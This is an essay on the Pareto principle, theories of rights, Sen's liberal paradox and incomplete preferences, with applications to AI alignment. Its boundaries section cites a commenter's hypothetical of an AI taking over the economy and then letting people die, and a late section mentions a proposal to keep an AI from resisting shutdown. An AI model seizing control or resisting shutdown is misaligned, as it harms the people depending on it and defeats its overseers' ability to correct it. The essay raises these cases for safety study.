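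So most of the moral disagreement is about the selection rule. The Pareto comparison cannot settle whether the 4 extra points Ana gets from A matter more than the 1 point Ben and Cleo would each get from B. Markey-Towler complains that economists decide such questions while appearing to do mathematics. He cites work by Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez that supports a very high top rate of income tax by assuming that extra welfare for the richest adds nothing to the welfare of society. They may be right, but the Pareto principle cannot show it. The reply therefore defends Pareto constraints by giving up the claim that they can guide choice on their own.

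### A machine with two owners

Pareto optimality can still have surprising consequences. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties, perhaps two countries, that build a machine to act for both. They have different aims and different beliefs about the world. Each knows what the other believes and sees no reason to change its mind. Critch asks which policies for the machine are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would do better for both parties by their own expectations.

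If the machine can choose between policies at random at the start, these are the policies that maximise a weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities. The weights might seem to be fixed, as in a company where each owner keeps the same share. Critch proves that they generally have to change. After the machine has taken actions $a$ and made observations $o$, it should choose its next action to maximise

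$$w_1\,P_1(o\mid a)\,E_1[U_1\mid o,a]+w_2\,P_2(o\mid a)\,E_2[U_2\mid o,a].$$

Here $w_j$ is party $j$'s starting weight, $P_j(o\mid a)$ is the probability that party $j$ assigned to those observations, and $E_j$ is the expected value of that party's utility $U_j$ according to its own beliefs. The machine therefore shifts priority towards the party whose beliefs better predicted what the machine has seen.

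Suppose the parties start with equal weights and the machine observes something to which the first party gave a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. The new weights are in the ratio

$$0.5\times0.8:0.5\times0.2=0.4:0.1,$$

so they become 0.8 and 0.2. If the machine must then choose between 3 points for the first party and 10 for the second, it compares $0.8\times3=2.4$ with $0.2\times10=2$ and favours the first party. With equal weights it would have favoured the second. Another observation with the same probabilities would raise the first party's weight to about 0.94.

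The shift works like a bet. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects $0.9\times30=27$. Sharing it equally would give each 20. A robot with fixed weights cannot match this policy for both owners, because it will always share the cake if the weights are roughly equal and always favour the same owner if they are unequal enough.

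Pareto optimality rules out fixed weights for owners who disagree about the facts, even though fixed weights look fair. This is a good answer to the objection that it has no consequences. If the owners have the same beliefs, they assign the same probabilities, so the weights never change and the result is an ordinary weighted sum.

The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, however. A machine that gives the first party a weight of 1 and ignores the second is also Pareto optimal. Critch concludes that Pareto optimality is not an adequate solution on its own. The parties also have to consider what each could get without a deal, so the baseline matters again. They have a reason to lie about it, because a party that exaggerates its alternatives may be offered a larger weight.

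It is also doubtful whether the machine should honour such bets. Alice and Bob can both expect 27 only because they disagree. If the true chance of red is $q$, their expected amounts are $30q$ and $30(1-q)$, which add up to 30, so at least one of them can expect no more than 15. Sharing would have given that person 20. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against the principle that policymakers must prefer whatever has the higher expected value for each person. They consider choices where a slightly lower expected value for everyone would greatly improve the results for those who end up worst off. Sharing the cake is such a choice because it lowers what Alice and Bob each expect but ensures that both get some.

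### Selecting by agreement

We could let the people affected choose instead of giving the agent a formula. If Ana, Ben and Cleo agree on B, their agreement gives the agent a reason to choose B that no Pareto comparison could. Contractualism, the view that moral rules rest on agreement, develops this idea. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every principle that permits it is one that someone could reasonably reject. A contractualist approach to AI alignment would give an AI standards that the people it affects have agreed to, or could not reasonably reject.

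Reasonable rejection is hard to apply, even with three people. Suppose each person's complaint against an option is the number of points they lose compared with the best permitted option for them. The largest complaint against B is then 4, from Ana or Cleo, which is smaller than the largest against A (5, from Cleo) or C (5, from Ana). But if we compare the options two at a time, A beats B, because Ana would lose 4 by moving from A to B, while Ben and Cleo would each lose only 1 by moving from B to A. C beats B for the same reason. On Scanlon's view, people can also complain that they are badly off to begin with, which might favour B again. People who accept contractualism can therefore still disagree about which option it selects.

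Actual agreement needs a procedure, though not a theory of complaints. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose using social choice theory throughout the development of an AI system. Social choice theory is the study of how to combine conflicting preferences into a joint decision. People would have a say in whether to build the system, what data to train it on, how to label the data, what kind of model to use and what to train it to do. A small number of developers usually make these decisions now. Many people have no views about model architecture, but they may care about its effects, such as how much energy a system uses or whether anyone can explain its decisions. Advocacy groups or regulators could represent them.

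These decisions would narrow the choice long before the AI faced Ana, Ben and Cleo. They would also raise the question of whose preferences should count for more at each stage. Bachmann and colleagues think people should settle that democratically as well, perhaps through a council advised by experts. Somebody would still have to decide who sits on the council and how it votes. If it needed unanimity, any member could hold out for a better deal. Ben gains nothing from A or C, so he would lose nothing by refusing both until the others accepted B. But if Ana and Cleo refused B, the agent would be left with S, which is worse for all three than B. Majority voting would avoid that deadlock, but without the no-worse-off rule Ana and Ben could outvote Cleo and choose D.

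## Rights as protection against being made worse off

If Ana and Ben vote for D, Cleo loses a point, and she can stop them only if she has a right that a majority cannot override. One such right, called a Pareto-style right here, is a claim not to be made worse off than a baseline without one's consent. Cleo can waive this right, whereas the no-worse-off rule forbids D even if she is happy to accept it. She might agree to D because Ana pays her or because she would like the others to have 12.

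### Four ideas of a right

Amartya Sen defined rights by their effect on how society ranks outcomes. You are *decisive* over a pair of outcomes if society must rank them as you do, whatever anyone else prefers. One of Sen's examples is whether you sleep on your back or your belly, which he thinks should be up to you even if most of the community wants you to sleep on your back.

Nozick treats rights as side constraints, meaning limits on how people may treat each other, rather than as a way to rank outcomes. They rule out certain actions regardless of which outcome would be best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, these rights bind governments as well as individuals and do not depend on any social contract. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) explains why they differ from a goal of having fewer violations.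 Even if violating an innocent person's rights would prevent a mob from rampaging and violating the rights of many others, Nozick forbids it, because a right limits how you may treat that person, whatever the total number of violations.

In *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008) trace a fourth idea from a remark of Nozick's through work by Peter Gärdenfors, by Robert Sugden, and by Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Suzumura himself. These writers describe rights as the moves open to each person in a game. A *game form* lists the players, the strategies each may choose, and the outcome of every combination of strategies, but not what the players want. In Gärdenfors's version, someone with the right to wear a black shirt can make sure that she wears one, and other people's choices settle the rest of the outcome.

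The table applies each idea to three cases.

| | Smoking near others | Reading a banned book | Opening a competing shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-style right | Needs the neighbours' consent, if the baseline is clean air | Allowed, unless disapproval counts as a loss | Needs the rival's consent, if the baseline is her present income |
| Sen | Society can make the smoker or a neighbour decisive, but not both | The reader is decisive | The newcomer is decisive, if society treats opening a shop as a personal matter |
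| Nozick | Depends largely on who owns the place | Nobody may stop the reader | Nobody may stop the newcomer |
| Moves in a game | The rules may let people smoke freely or only with permission | Each person may read or not | The newcomer may open, and the rival may cut her prices |

Business competition is an awkward case for Pareto-style rights. If Ana earns \$400 a week from her bakery and Ben's new one next door cuts that to \$300, we can't dismiss her complaint as mere disapproval. Yet most people think Ben may open his shop without asking her. Measuring losses against what people are entitled to gives that answer if Ana is entitled to her oven and flour but not to her customers. What people may do then depends mostly on the list of entitlements, and the result is close to Nozick's view.

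### Prude and Lewd

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) proves that even a very small amount of liberty, as Sen defines it, can conflict with the Pareto principle. In his best-known example, there is a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and either Prude reads it ($a$), Lewd reads it ($b$), or no one does ($c$).

Prude wants no one to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it, so he ranks $c$ first, then $a$, then $b$. Lewd hates censorship but likes the thought of Prude having to read the book even more than reading it himself, so he ranks $a$ first, then $b$, then $c$.

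Now suppose that each is decisive over whether he reads the book or no one does. Writing $\succ$ for "society ranks above", we get three results:

- Prude prefers $c$ to $a$, so $c\succ a$.
- Lewd prefers $b$ to $c$, so $b\succ c$.
- Both prefer $a$ to $b$, so by the Pareto principle $a\succ b$.

Together these make a cycle,

$$a\succ b\succ c\succ a,$$

and whichever option society chooses, it ranks another one higher.

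The theorem applies beyond this example. It shows that three conditions conflict: society has a best option whatever people's preferences are, it ranks one option above another when everyone prefers the first, and at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair. If the pairs have no option in common, say $w$ and $x$ for Prude and $y$ and $z$ for Lewd, suppose Prude ranks the four in the order $z,w,x,y$ and Lewd in the order $x,y,z,w$. Then $w\succ x$ because of Prude and $y\succ z$ because of Lewd. Both prefer $x$ to $y$ and $z$ to $w$, so society's ranking is the cycle $w\succ x\succ y\succ z\succ w$, which has no best option. If both people are decisive over the same pair, they contradict each other whenever they disagree about it.

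Sen concluded that the Pareto principle should give way. *The Construction of Rights* (Dowding and van Hees 2003) points out that this principle can be seen as a right, because it makes the group of all individuals decisive over every pair of alternatives. On that reading, the theorem shows a conflict between individual rights and a right of the whole group. But the group's right is hard to defend in this case, since Prude and Lewd agree on $a$ only because each cares so much about what the other reads.

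### Giving each of them a copy

With only one copy of the book, it is unclear whether Lewd can still read it if Prude does. Salles and Zhang, in *Rights Revisited, and Limited*, remove the ambiguity by letting each man decide independently whether to read it. The table shows how each man ranks the four outcomes, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst.

| | Lewd reads | Lewd does not read |
|---|---|---|
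| Prude reads | Prude 1, Lewd 4 | Prude 3, Lewd 3 |
| Prude does not read | Prude 2, Lewd 2 | Prude 4, Lewd 1 |

Whatever Lewd does, Prude does better by not reading (2 instead of 1, or 4 instead of 3). Likewise, Lewd does better by reading, whatever Prude does. So Lewd reads, Prude doesn't, and each gets 2, although both would prefer the outcome in which Prude reads and Lewd doesn't. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each man has exercised his right and no right has been violated, but the result is Pareto-dominated. The cycle disappears because society is no longer asked to rank the outcomes. Suzumura and Yoshihara stress that describing rights as moves was never meant to resolve Sen's paradox, and that other researchers have proved versions of the paradox for game forms.

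Prude and Lewd could agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't. Their Pareto-style rights permit this, since both consent. But each would gain by cheating, so somebody would have to check that Prude was reading at home and that Lewd wasn't. A liberal can reasonably object to that policing even though both men would welcome the result.

Game forms also don't determine who gets which moves. Suzumura and Yoshihara imagine a smoker and a non-smoker in a train compartment. The smoker would most like to smoke alone, but would rather smoke in company than not smoke. The non-smoker would most like to stay in clean air, but would rather leave than sit in smoke. If the smoker is free to smoke and the non-smoker is free to leave, each does so. If the smoker needs the non-smoker's permission to smoke, both stay and nobody smokes.

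Sen replied to the game theorists that the important question is how society decides which moves to allow, and that answering it leads back to outcomes and preferences. Suzumura and Yoshihara propose that people choose the rules before they play, and allow that each person may care about the rules themselves as well as the outcomes they lead to. Suzumura and Yoshihara identify conditions under which a democratic procedure can choose rules that are liberal, lead to efficient outcomes and work whatever preferences people turn out to have. Where those conditions hold, people can assign rights by a vote, but they need a theory of collective choice to do it.

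### What rights leave undecided

Rights that only exclude options are open to the impotence objection. Suppose everyone's rights rule out D and E, and Ana, Ben and Cleo are each free to bring about any one of the remaining options. Ana will choose A if she moves first, and Cleo will choose C if she does. B is the only option that helps all three, but it comes about only if Ben moves first.

Wealth and luck can also decide who ends up worse off. If Ana has more savings than Ben, she can sell bread below cost until his bakery closes, and on Nozick's view she has violated none of his rights. Dowding and van Hees give the example of the right to buy a concert ticket. Everyone can have this right even when there are more people than seats, so a queue or a lottery has to determine who gets in.

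One response is to strengthen people's rights until they protect against such losses. But if everyone has a Pareto-style right against any loss, any baker who would lose business to a new bakery can veto it. This veto has the same status quo bias as the no-worse-off rule. Suppose the baseline is how people fared before. If the compartment is already full of smoke when the non-smoker arrives, the smoker can veto a ban, and if the air is clean, the non-smoker can veto smoking.

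Nozick replies that rights are meant only to limit the options, not to select among them. This is persuasive when the remaining options are about equally good, as with sleeping on one's back or one's belly, but less so when they differ greatly in value. Suppose a chemist has made an antidote that could save a hundred people, whom he had no part in poisoning. On Nozick's view, the chemist has the right to give it away, sell it or pour it down the drain.

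Nozick can consistently say that pouring the antidote away would be monstrous and that the chemist has no enforceable duty to share it. Most chemists would know what to do without a theory of rights. But an agent guided only by this constraint would have no reason to save the hundred people. The constraint does guide anyone considering taking the antidote by force, by requiring them to let the hundred people die.

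*Two Conceptions of Rights* (Brink, 2024) describes a different view, on which rights are "contributory", meaning that they are especially important reasons that often settle a question but that other reasons can outweigh. The chemist's ownership would then count against taking the antidote without making it wrong. This avoids the worst result, but it brings back the weighing that absolute constraints were supposed to make unnecessary.

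### Exercising rights together

Philosophers call a set of rights *compossible* if everyone can exercise theirs at the same time without creating conflicting duties. Dowding and van Hees argue that no set of rights worth the name is compossible. Sen's theorem supports this claim, but anyone willing to drop the Pareto principle can avoid the theorem's conclusion. Dowding and van Hees therefore also use a result by the philosopher Allan Gibbard that does not assume the principle.

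Gibbard makes each person decisive over every pair of outcomes that differ only in a feature of that person's own life. To see how this fails, suppose Prude now wants to do whatever Lewd does, and Lewd wants to do the opposite of Prude. Write $(r,n)$ for the outcome in which Prude reads and Lewd does not. Prude's rights give $(r,r)\succ(n,r)$ and $(n,n)\succ(r,n)$, because in each pair only his own behaviour changes. Lewd's give $(r,n)\succ(r,r)$ and $(n,r)\succ(n,n)$. The result is another cycle:

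$$(r,n)\succ(r,r)\succ(n,r)\succ(n,n)\succ(r,n).$$

These rights don't conflict if they are rules about who may do what, since each man can open or close his book as he likes. They conflict only if each man's right has to guarantee that he gets his way on the matter. Dowding and van Hees make a similar criticism of Sen, whose definition turns every right into a power over results. His definition also leaves no room for having a right without exercising it, though we normally think that someone who never reads still has the right to read.

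The philosopher Hillel Steiner tries to ensure that all rights can be exercised together by attaching them to particular acts at particular times and places. Dowding and van Hees reply that two people cannot both have the right to post letters in the same box at exactly the same time, because they cannot both do it. Your right to post a letter might then cover only the five minutes after three o'clock. Such rights would never conflict, but they would no longer resemble what people mean by a right.

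Pareto-style rights do better on this test. If the baseline is an available option, staying there satisfies everyone's claim, as S does when Ana, Ben and Cleo are each entitled to 4. But S may then be the only option that satisfies all three claims, which is the first form of the impotence objection. If each person is instead entitled to 6, none of the six options satisfies everyone, so their rights are not compossible either.

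Dowding and van Hees suggest that we stop requiring guarantees. To decide whether someone has a right $R$, such as free speech, they consider particular ways of exercising it, $r_1,\dots,r_k$, and the probability $p(r_i)$ that nothing will prevent each one. The extent of the person's freedom is then

$$\varphi(R)=\varphi\big(p(r_1),\dots,p(r_k)\big),$$

and the person has the right in practice if this figure exceeds a threshold. Suppose someone could protest in three places, with chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of not being stopped. If $\varphi$ is the highest chance, it equals 0.9. If it is the average, it equals 0.6. With a threshold of 0.8, the person has the right on the first measure and lacks it on the second.

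Dowding and van Hees leave the choice between such measures open. They let the threshold vary with how important a right is, how much it costs to protect, and why people are unable to exercise it. An official who refuses your valid registration card violates your right to vote, but a traffic jam that keeps you from the polling station doesn't. When rights clash, we have to look at the reasons for them and at other moral considerations.

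A threshold would also loosen a Pareto-style right. If everyone has a right to a 99% chance of not losing, the earlier plan that gave each of 10,000 people a 0.1% risk of losing violates no one's right. An agent could then do a great deal for large numbers of people, but people would no longer be guaranteed not to lose.

### Partial vetoes

Another way to reconcile rights with the Pareto principle is to weaken the rights. *The Distribution of Rights in Society*, an early response to Sen's paradox, proposed this. Salles and Zhang discuss a version they call limited rights, which Salles had studied in earlier work. If you have a limited right over $x$ and $y$ and you prefer $x$, society may not rank $y$ above $x$, but it may treat them as tied, so you have a partial veto rather than the power to impose your ranking.

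One simple method that satisfies both this condition and the Pareto principle is to rank $x$ above $y$ if everyone prefers $x$, and to treat every other pair as tied. In the case with one copy of the book, Prude reading then ranks above Lewd reading, and no one reading ties with both. This removes the cycle but does little for Lewd, because society can choose Prude reading or no one reading, and never Lewd reading. The method also gives everyone a partial veto over every pair, so Prude has as much say over Lewd's reading as Lewd does. It mostly turns pairs that the Pareto comparison leaves unranked into ties, and a larger group would usually have many options tied for best.

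These ties are also odd, because two options can each tie with a third while one of them ranks above the other. If we rule this out by requiring "at least as good as" to be transitive in society's ranking, the impossibility returns. Prude's limited right makes $c$ at least as good as $a$, and Lewd's makes $b$ at least as good as $c$. So $b$ must be at least as good as $a$, but the Pareto principle ranks $b$ below $a$.

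Salles and Zhang also apply the idea directly to choices, without a ranking. If society may choose the option you like less from your pair, it must be willing to choose the one you like more as well. Their example is an employer and her servant. The employer has a limited right over whether she sleeps on her back or her side, and the servant over whether she takes a bath or a shower. Each also cares about the other's habits, because baths make the servant sleepy and sleeping on her back puts the employer in a bad mood. From best to worst, they rank four options:

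- Employer: shower, back, side, bath.
- Servant: side, bath, shower, back.

Both prefer the shower to the back, and the side to the bath, so the Pareto principle excludes the back and the bath. Society may choose the side only if it may also choose the back, and the shower only if it may also choose the bath. This excludes the side and the shower too, so no option is left.

Under Sen's definition of a right, if the employer slightly prefers sleeping on her back, society may not choose an outcome in which she sleeps on her side. Limited rights correct this oddity by allowing her to do either. This makes rights look more like permissions, but they still conflict with the Pareto principle.

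### Protecting a smaller sphere

The trouble between Prude and Lewd comes from their interest in each other's reading, so we could disregard that interest. If we count only what each man reads himself, Prude is better off not reading and Lewd is better off reading. The outcome in which Lewd reads is then at least as good for both men as any alternative, and the cycle disappears.

Dowding and van Hees object that it is hard to say which preferences are meddlesome. Most of us want the people who love us to care how our lives go, even when they disagree with us about it. The same difficulty affects other accounts of liberty. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* finds that a version of Sen's paradox arises for the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican idea of freedom, on which being free means not being under someone else's arbitrary power, and that restricting people's preferences does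 not easily resolve it.

Some AI researchers want to define the protected sphere without mentioning preferences. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* collects their proposals. Critch uses "boundary" for an approximate causal separation between regions, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a yard, a digital firewall or a national border. He treats boundaries as more basic than preferences. Davidad wants an AI to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which he considers far less ambitious than teaching it human values.

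The formal tool is a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once you know the state of the blanket, you can learn nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. An AI could in principle detect a breach of a person's blanket without knowing what anyone wants. Prude's disapproval would then give him no claim against Lewd, and hostile people could not veto an AI's actions merely by objecting to them.

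This rule gives the answers most people would expect in the earlier cases. Smoke enters the neighbour's lungs, whereas Lewd's reading and Ben's bakery cross nobody's boundary. But other people's breath enters our lungs too, so someone must decide how much crossing matters. National borders and fences raise political questions about which boundaries deserve protection.

The rule also leaves out important harms. According to an explanation of davidad's plan in the compilation, the plan would probably not save people from cancer, which develops inside the boundary, though it could protect them from violence and pandemics. Davidad can accept this because he wants only to prevent catastrophe. A commenter on the compilation raises a more serious case, in which an AI takes over the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run things themselves, and then stops maintaining the systems that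 keep them alive. Everyone dies, though the AI has crossed no boundary. The commenter adds that the rule would forbid a surgeon to operate and would have forbidden anyone to kill Hitler in 1940.

The compilation's author answers that the surgeon's patient has consented, and that an AI which promised to support people would be stealing from them if it stopped. In the Hitler case, the author considers a rule of minimising total boundary violations, but worries that this gets close to utilitarianism. Nozick also rejects this kind of counting. The answer about promises fails if the AI never made one. A Pareto-style right does better there, because people who were alive before the AI stopped work are clearly worse off once they are dead. But with the same baseline, it would also protect Ana's bakery from competition.

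### Kaplow and Shavell's argument

Chang observes that economists normally assume any reasonable idea of social welfare must respect the Pareto principle. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem, which earlier counted against giving weight to promises, also applies to rights. A formula that gives rights some weight for their own sake, and whose rankings change continuously with welfare, will sometimes favour a policy that is worse for everyone.

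For example, suppose the formula is total welfare minus 6 for each rights violation. Policy $x$ violates no rights and gives Ana, Ben and Cleo a welfare of 4 each, so it scores 12. Policy $y$ violates one of Ana's rights and gives them 5 each, so it scores $15-6=9$. The agent chooses $x$, which leaves all three one point worse off than they would be under $y$.

The best reply in this example is to ask Ana to waive her right. She gains a point if she does, and the agent can then give everyone 5 without violating anything. A Pareto-style right therefore need not stop a change that benefits everyone, as long as transaction costs don't keep the agent from getting people's consent.

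Nozick can also deny that he has a formula for ranking policies, in which case the theorem does not apply to his view. Someone can refuse to violate a right while agreeing that violating it would make everybody better off. Exercising rights can still leave everybody worse off, as when Prude and Lewd exercise theirs and end up with 2 each instead of 3.

For that case, Sen's own answer is more convincing. Lewd ranks the swap higher only because he enjoys the thought of Prude reading the book, and Prude ranks it higher only because it keeps the book from Lewd. If such satisfactions shouldn't count against either man's liberty, a standard isn't defective for forgoing them. Kaplow and Shavell count such concerns as part of well-being, so for them the swap is an improvement, and the only reason to hesitate would be the difficulty of ensuring that Prude keeps reading.

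## An agent that moves only when all its standards agree

The columns of the six-option table have stood for three people, but they could also be three standards used by one agent. Suppose Nora is thinking of changing jobs and rates each job for pay, free time and interest. Her present job, S, scores 4 on each. Job A pays much better (9) and is otherwise the same, B is slightly better in every way, and C is much more interesting. D has excellent pay and hours but is a little duller (12, 12 and 3), and E pays less than S. Even if Nora has no exchange rate between pay, time and interest, she can follow the improvements-only rule. She will leave S for A, B or C, but not for D or E.

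When the columns stood for people, D was wrong because Cleo lost a point for the sake of Ana and Ben. Nora would sacrifice nobody by taking D, and she turns it down only because she can't say whether so much money and time make up for a duller job. Orthodox decision theory treats this as a failure of rationality, since it requires complete preferences. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield object that people like Nora are common and that the orthodox theory gives them no guidance, and they argue for revising it.

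### Several utility functions instead of one

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences between lotteries meet a few conditions, including completeness, acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a single utility function. They remarked that without completeness one might get a utility with many dimensions, but did not work it out. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, did. Write $p\succsim q$ if the agent considers lottery $p$ at least as good as lottery $q$, and $E_p(u)$ for the expected value of $u$ under $p$. Their theorem covers any finite set of prizes and many infinite ones. It keeps three conditions:

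- Preferences are transitive.
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes how they compare.
- A comparison that holds all along a converging sequence of lotteries also holds at the limit.

Preferences meet these conditions exactly when there is a set $U$ of utility functions such that

$$p\succsim q\quad\text{if and only if}\quad E_p(u)\geq E_q(u)\ \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U.$$

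If $U$ has one member, this is the ordinary theory. If $U$ has several, the agent strictly prefers $p$ to an alternative when no function in $U$ gives $p$ a lower expected value and at least one gives it a higher one. This is a Pareto improvement, with utility functions in place of people.

More than one set $U$ can describe the same preferences. If Nora adopted "pay plus free time" as a fourth standard, her preferences would stay the same, because a job that scores higher than another on both pay and free time also scores higher on their sum. We therefore can't tell from her preferences how many standards she has in mind.

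There is also always a single utility function that respects every preference the agent has. For Nora, the total of the three ratings is one such function. But the total also ranks pairs that she doesn't, such as S and D, so nobody could work out her preferences from it. Dubra and colleagues add that maximising such a function leads to one option that nothing improves on, whereas the whole set $U$ identifies every such option.

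### Bewley's inertia

The theorem describes what Nora prefers, but not what she does when she prefers neither option. The economist Truman Bewley proposed an answer in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), a paper that first circulated in 1986. He assumes that people stay with the status quo unless they prefer the alternative, and he calls this inertia.

Bewley was writing about uncertain beliefs, so his agents have a set of probability distributions instead of a set of standards like Nora's. They prefer one gamble to another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Suppose someone thinks a new company's chance of surviving the year is somewhere between 40% and 60%. A bet that wins \$100 if it survives and loses \$100 if it fails has an expected value between −\$20 and \$20, so she refuses it, and she refuses the opposite bet for the same reason. Two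 people like this will bet against each other only if one person's lowest probability is above the other's highest. Bewley thought this might explain why people often disagree but, outside casinos and racetracks, seldom bet.

Bewley requires a gain under every distribution, so his condition matches the stricter Pareto comparison, which requires everyone to gain. His condition would let Nora leave S only for B.

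Bewley calls inertia an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it. He says it would be equally rational to choose something incomparable to the initial position. If Nora took D, she would not be acting against any of her preferences. He also has some trouble saying what the status quo is for someone who plans ahead. His basic idea is that turning down a new option means carrying on with previous plans, which may involve change. The agent's plans therefore help to set the baseline. If Nora has already agreed to start job D next month and her present employer then asks her to stay, inertia sends her to D, because S is not better than D.

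### The first step can fix the end

Suppose the other jobs come up one at a time. If A comes first, Nora takes it. She will then refuse B, which would cut her pay rating from 9 to 5, and C, which would cut it to 4. If B comes first, she takes it and later refuses A, because she would lose a point of free time and a point of interest. If C comes first, she takes it and refuses every other job, because each is worse on some standard. She can make only one improving move, so the order of the offers determines where she spends her career. She never moves to D from any other job.

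A small gain can rule out larger ones. If her employer raises her pay rating from 4 to 6, she accepts, and from then on she will refuse B and C because only A is still an improvement.

This kind of history-dependence rules out a single utility function over jobs. Nora keeps A when offered B, and a colleague with the same preferences keeps B when offered A, so neither job can be assigned the higher utility. The two jobs aren't tied either.

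### Ending up with less than one gave up

The usual argument against incomplete preferences is that other people can exploit them. Suppose Nora ignores inertia and accepts any job that isn't worse than her present one. She has A (9, 4, 4) and swaps it for B (5, 5, 5). Someone then offers her a version of A with lower pay (8, 4, 4), and she accepts because it still pays more than B and so isn't worse. She now has a worse job than the one she started with, although neither swap looked bad to her. A go-between could repeat these swaps and take a little more each time.

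Bewley's reply is that inertia prevents this, because every move Nora makes is then an improvement, and improvements cannot form a cycle.

She could protect herself and still change jobs by remembering every job she has given up and refusing any job that is worse than one of them. She can then move from A to B, and from B to C, but not from B to the inferior version of A. Her choices now depend on her past. Once she has given up A, she always keeps B when offered the inferior version of A, even though she has no preference between those two jobs. The more jobs she has given up, the more choices of this kind the rule settles.

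*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) defends the view that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation. A reader objected that its proposal closes all the gaps in the agent's preferences at the start. The objection has some force, because an agent that commits to one plan has settled its later choices in advance. But it could commit to that plan without preferring it to every other plan it might have picked, and in that sense its preferences are still incomplete.

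### A committee in which every member has a veto

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, interpreted incomplete preferences differently in *Why Subagents?* (2019). An agent might prefer a pizza with both pepperoni and mushrooms to a pizza with either, and either to plain cheese, but always keep whichever of pepperoni and mushroom it already has. It behaves like a committee of two, one member wanting pepperoni and the other mushrooms, that changes the order only if neither objects. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles, if the number of options is finite. On his reading, the agent really does want to keep the topping it has, rather than having a preference between the two that we have failed to discover.

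The committee need not match anything inside the agent. Nora has three standards, for example, but a committee of two can reproduce her preferences among the six jobs. One member ranks the jobs D, E, S, A, B, C from worst to best, and the other ranks them E, S, C, B, A, D. They agree that S beats E and that A, B and C each beat both E and S. These are the seven pairs that Nora ranks, and the members disagree about every other pair.

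Wentworth's main application is to financial markets. Traders make only deals that suit both sides, so nobody can easily exploit the market, yet in general it has no utility function. Its behavior depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which depends on past trades. The traders will never spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market can't prefer one distribution to another. Wentworth also hypothesizes that people may consist of negotiating subagents. He left uncertainty as an open problem, but for lotteries with known odds, the theorem of Dubra and colleagues already supplies the list of utility functions that a committee of subagents would need.

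### Packages and coin tosses

Wentworth later withdrew part of this. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that a committee whose members each have a veto misses gains that all of them want, an idea they credit to a colleague. They returned to the subject because the philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed using gaps in an AI's preferences to keep it from resisting shutdown.

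A simple case shows the problem. Nora's employer may propose two changes, X and Y, which affect her ratings as follows.

| Change | Pay | Free time | Does Nora accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | +10 | −1 | no |
| Y alone | −1 | +10 | no |
| X and Y together | +9 | +9 | yes |
| Fair coin between X and Y | +4.5 | +4.5 | yes, if she goes by expected ratings |

If the employer offers both changes at once, she accepts the package. If it offers X in March and Y in June, she refuses both and forgoes 9 points on each standard. Accepting X in March wouldn't be enough to get her the package, because in June she would still refuse Y rather than give up a point of pay. She would also have to commit in March to accepting Y in June.

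The coin toss is a weaker remedy. It helps only if Nora can't have both changes, and either result lowers one of her ratings by a point. If the two columns were two people, the toss would leave one of them worse off, and a rule about results would forbid it. Nora has less reason to mind, since the loss and the gain are both hers.

John Wentworth and David Lorell give the example of a pizza they share. David's utilities for mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are 1, 2 and 3, and John's are 2, 3 and 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. To simplify their setting, suppose that half the time they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. With both vetoes, David averages 2 and John 1.5. If they agree beforehand to give up those vetoes, David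 averages 2.5 and John 2.

Whether the bargain benefits both of them depends on how likely each starting topping is. If they start with anchovy three-quarters of the time, giving up both vetoes lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. If David gives up his veto with probability one-third, they end up with anchovy as often as before and with pepperoni in place of mushroom. David's average then rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

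They conclude that this kind of gain is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. Such an agent has a reason to commit itself to more complete preferences. Only preferences without such gaps are stable, and a single utility function can describe them.

Lotteries do allow some moves that seemed ruled out. From B, Nora would accept a fair coin flip between C and D, which has expected ratings of 8, 8 and 6. From A, she would accept a lottery with a three-quarters chance of D and a quarter chance of C, which has expected ratings of 10, 10 and 4.5. So an agent that can take lotteries and judges them by expected ratings need not stop at A or B, though it will stay at C or D once it gets there.

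But the pressure to accept packages need not make preferences complete. Nora could replace her two standards with two blends, one weighting pay at 80% and free time at 20%, and the other reversing those weights. X scores 7.8 on the blend that favours pay and 1.2 on the other, while Y scores 1.2 and 7.8. Both changes score above zero on both blends, so she accepts X in March and Y in June and gets the whole gain. She still has no preference between X and Y, because the blends rank them in opposite orders.

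She would still miss some gains. If each change were worth +10 on one standard and −9 on the other, it would be a gain on some of her blends and a loss on others, so she would refuse both changes and miss a combined gain of 1 point on each standard. The closer her weights are to each other, the smaller the gains she misses, and at some point they may not justify another commitment. The argument also works only if she expects both kinds of offer. If her employer only proposes changes like X, dropping her objection just leaves her with less free time.

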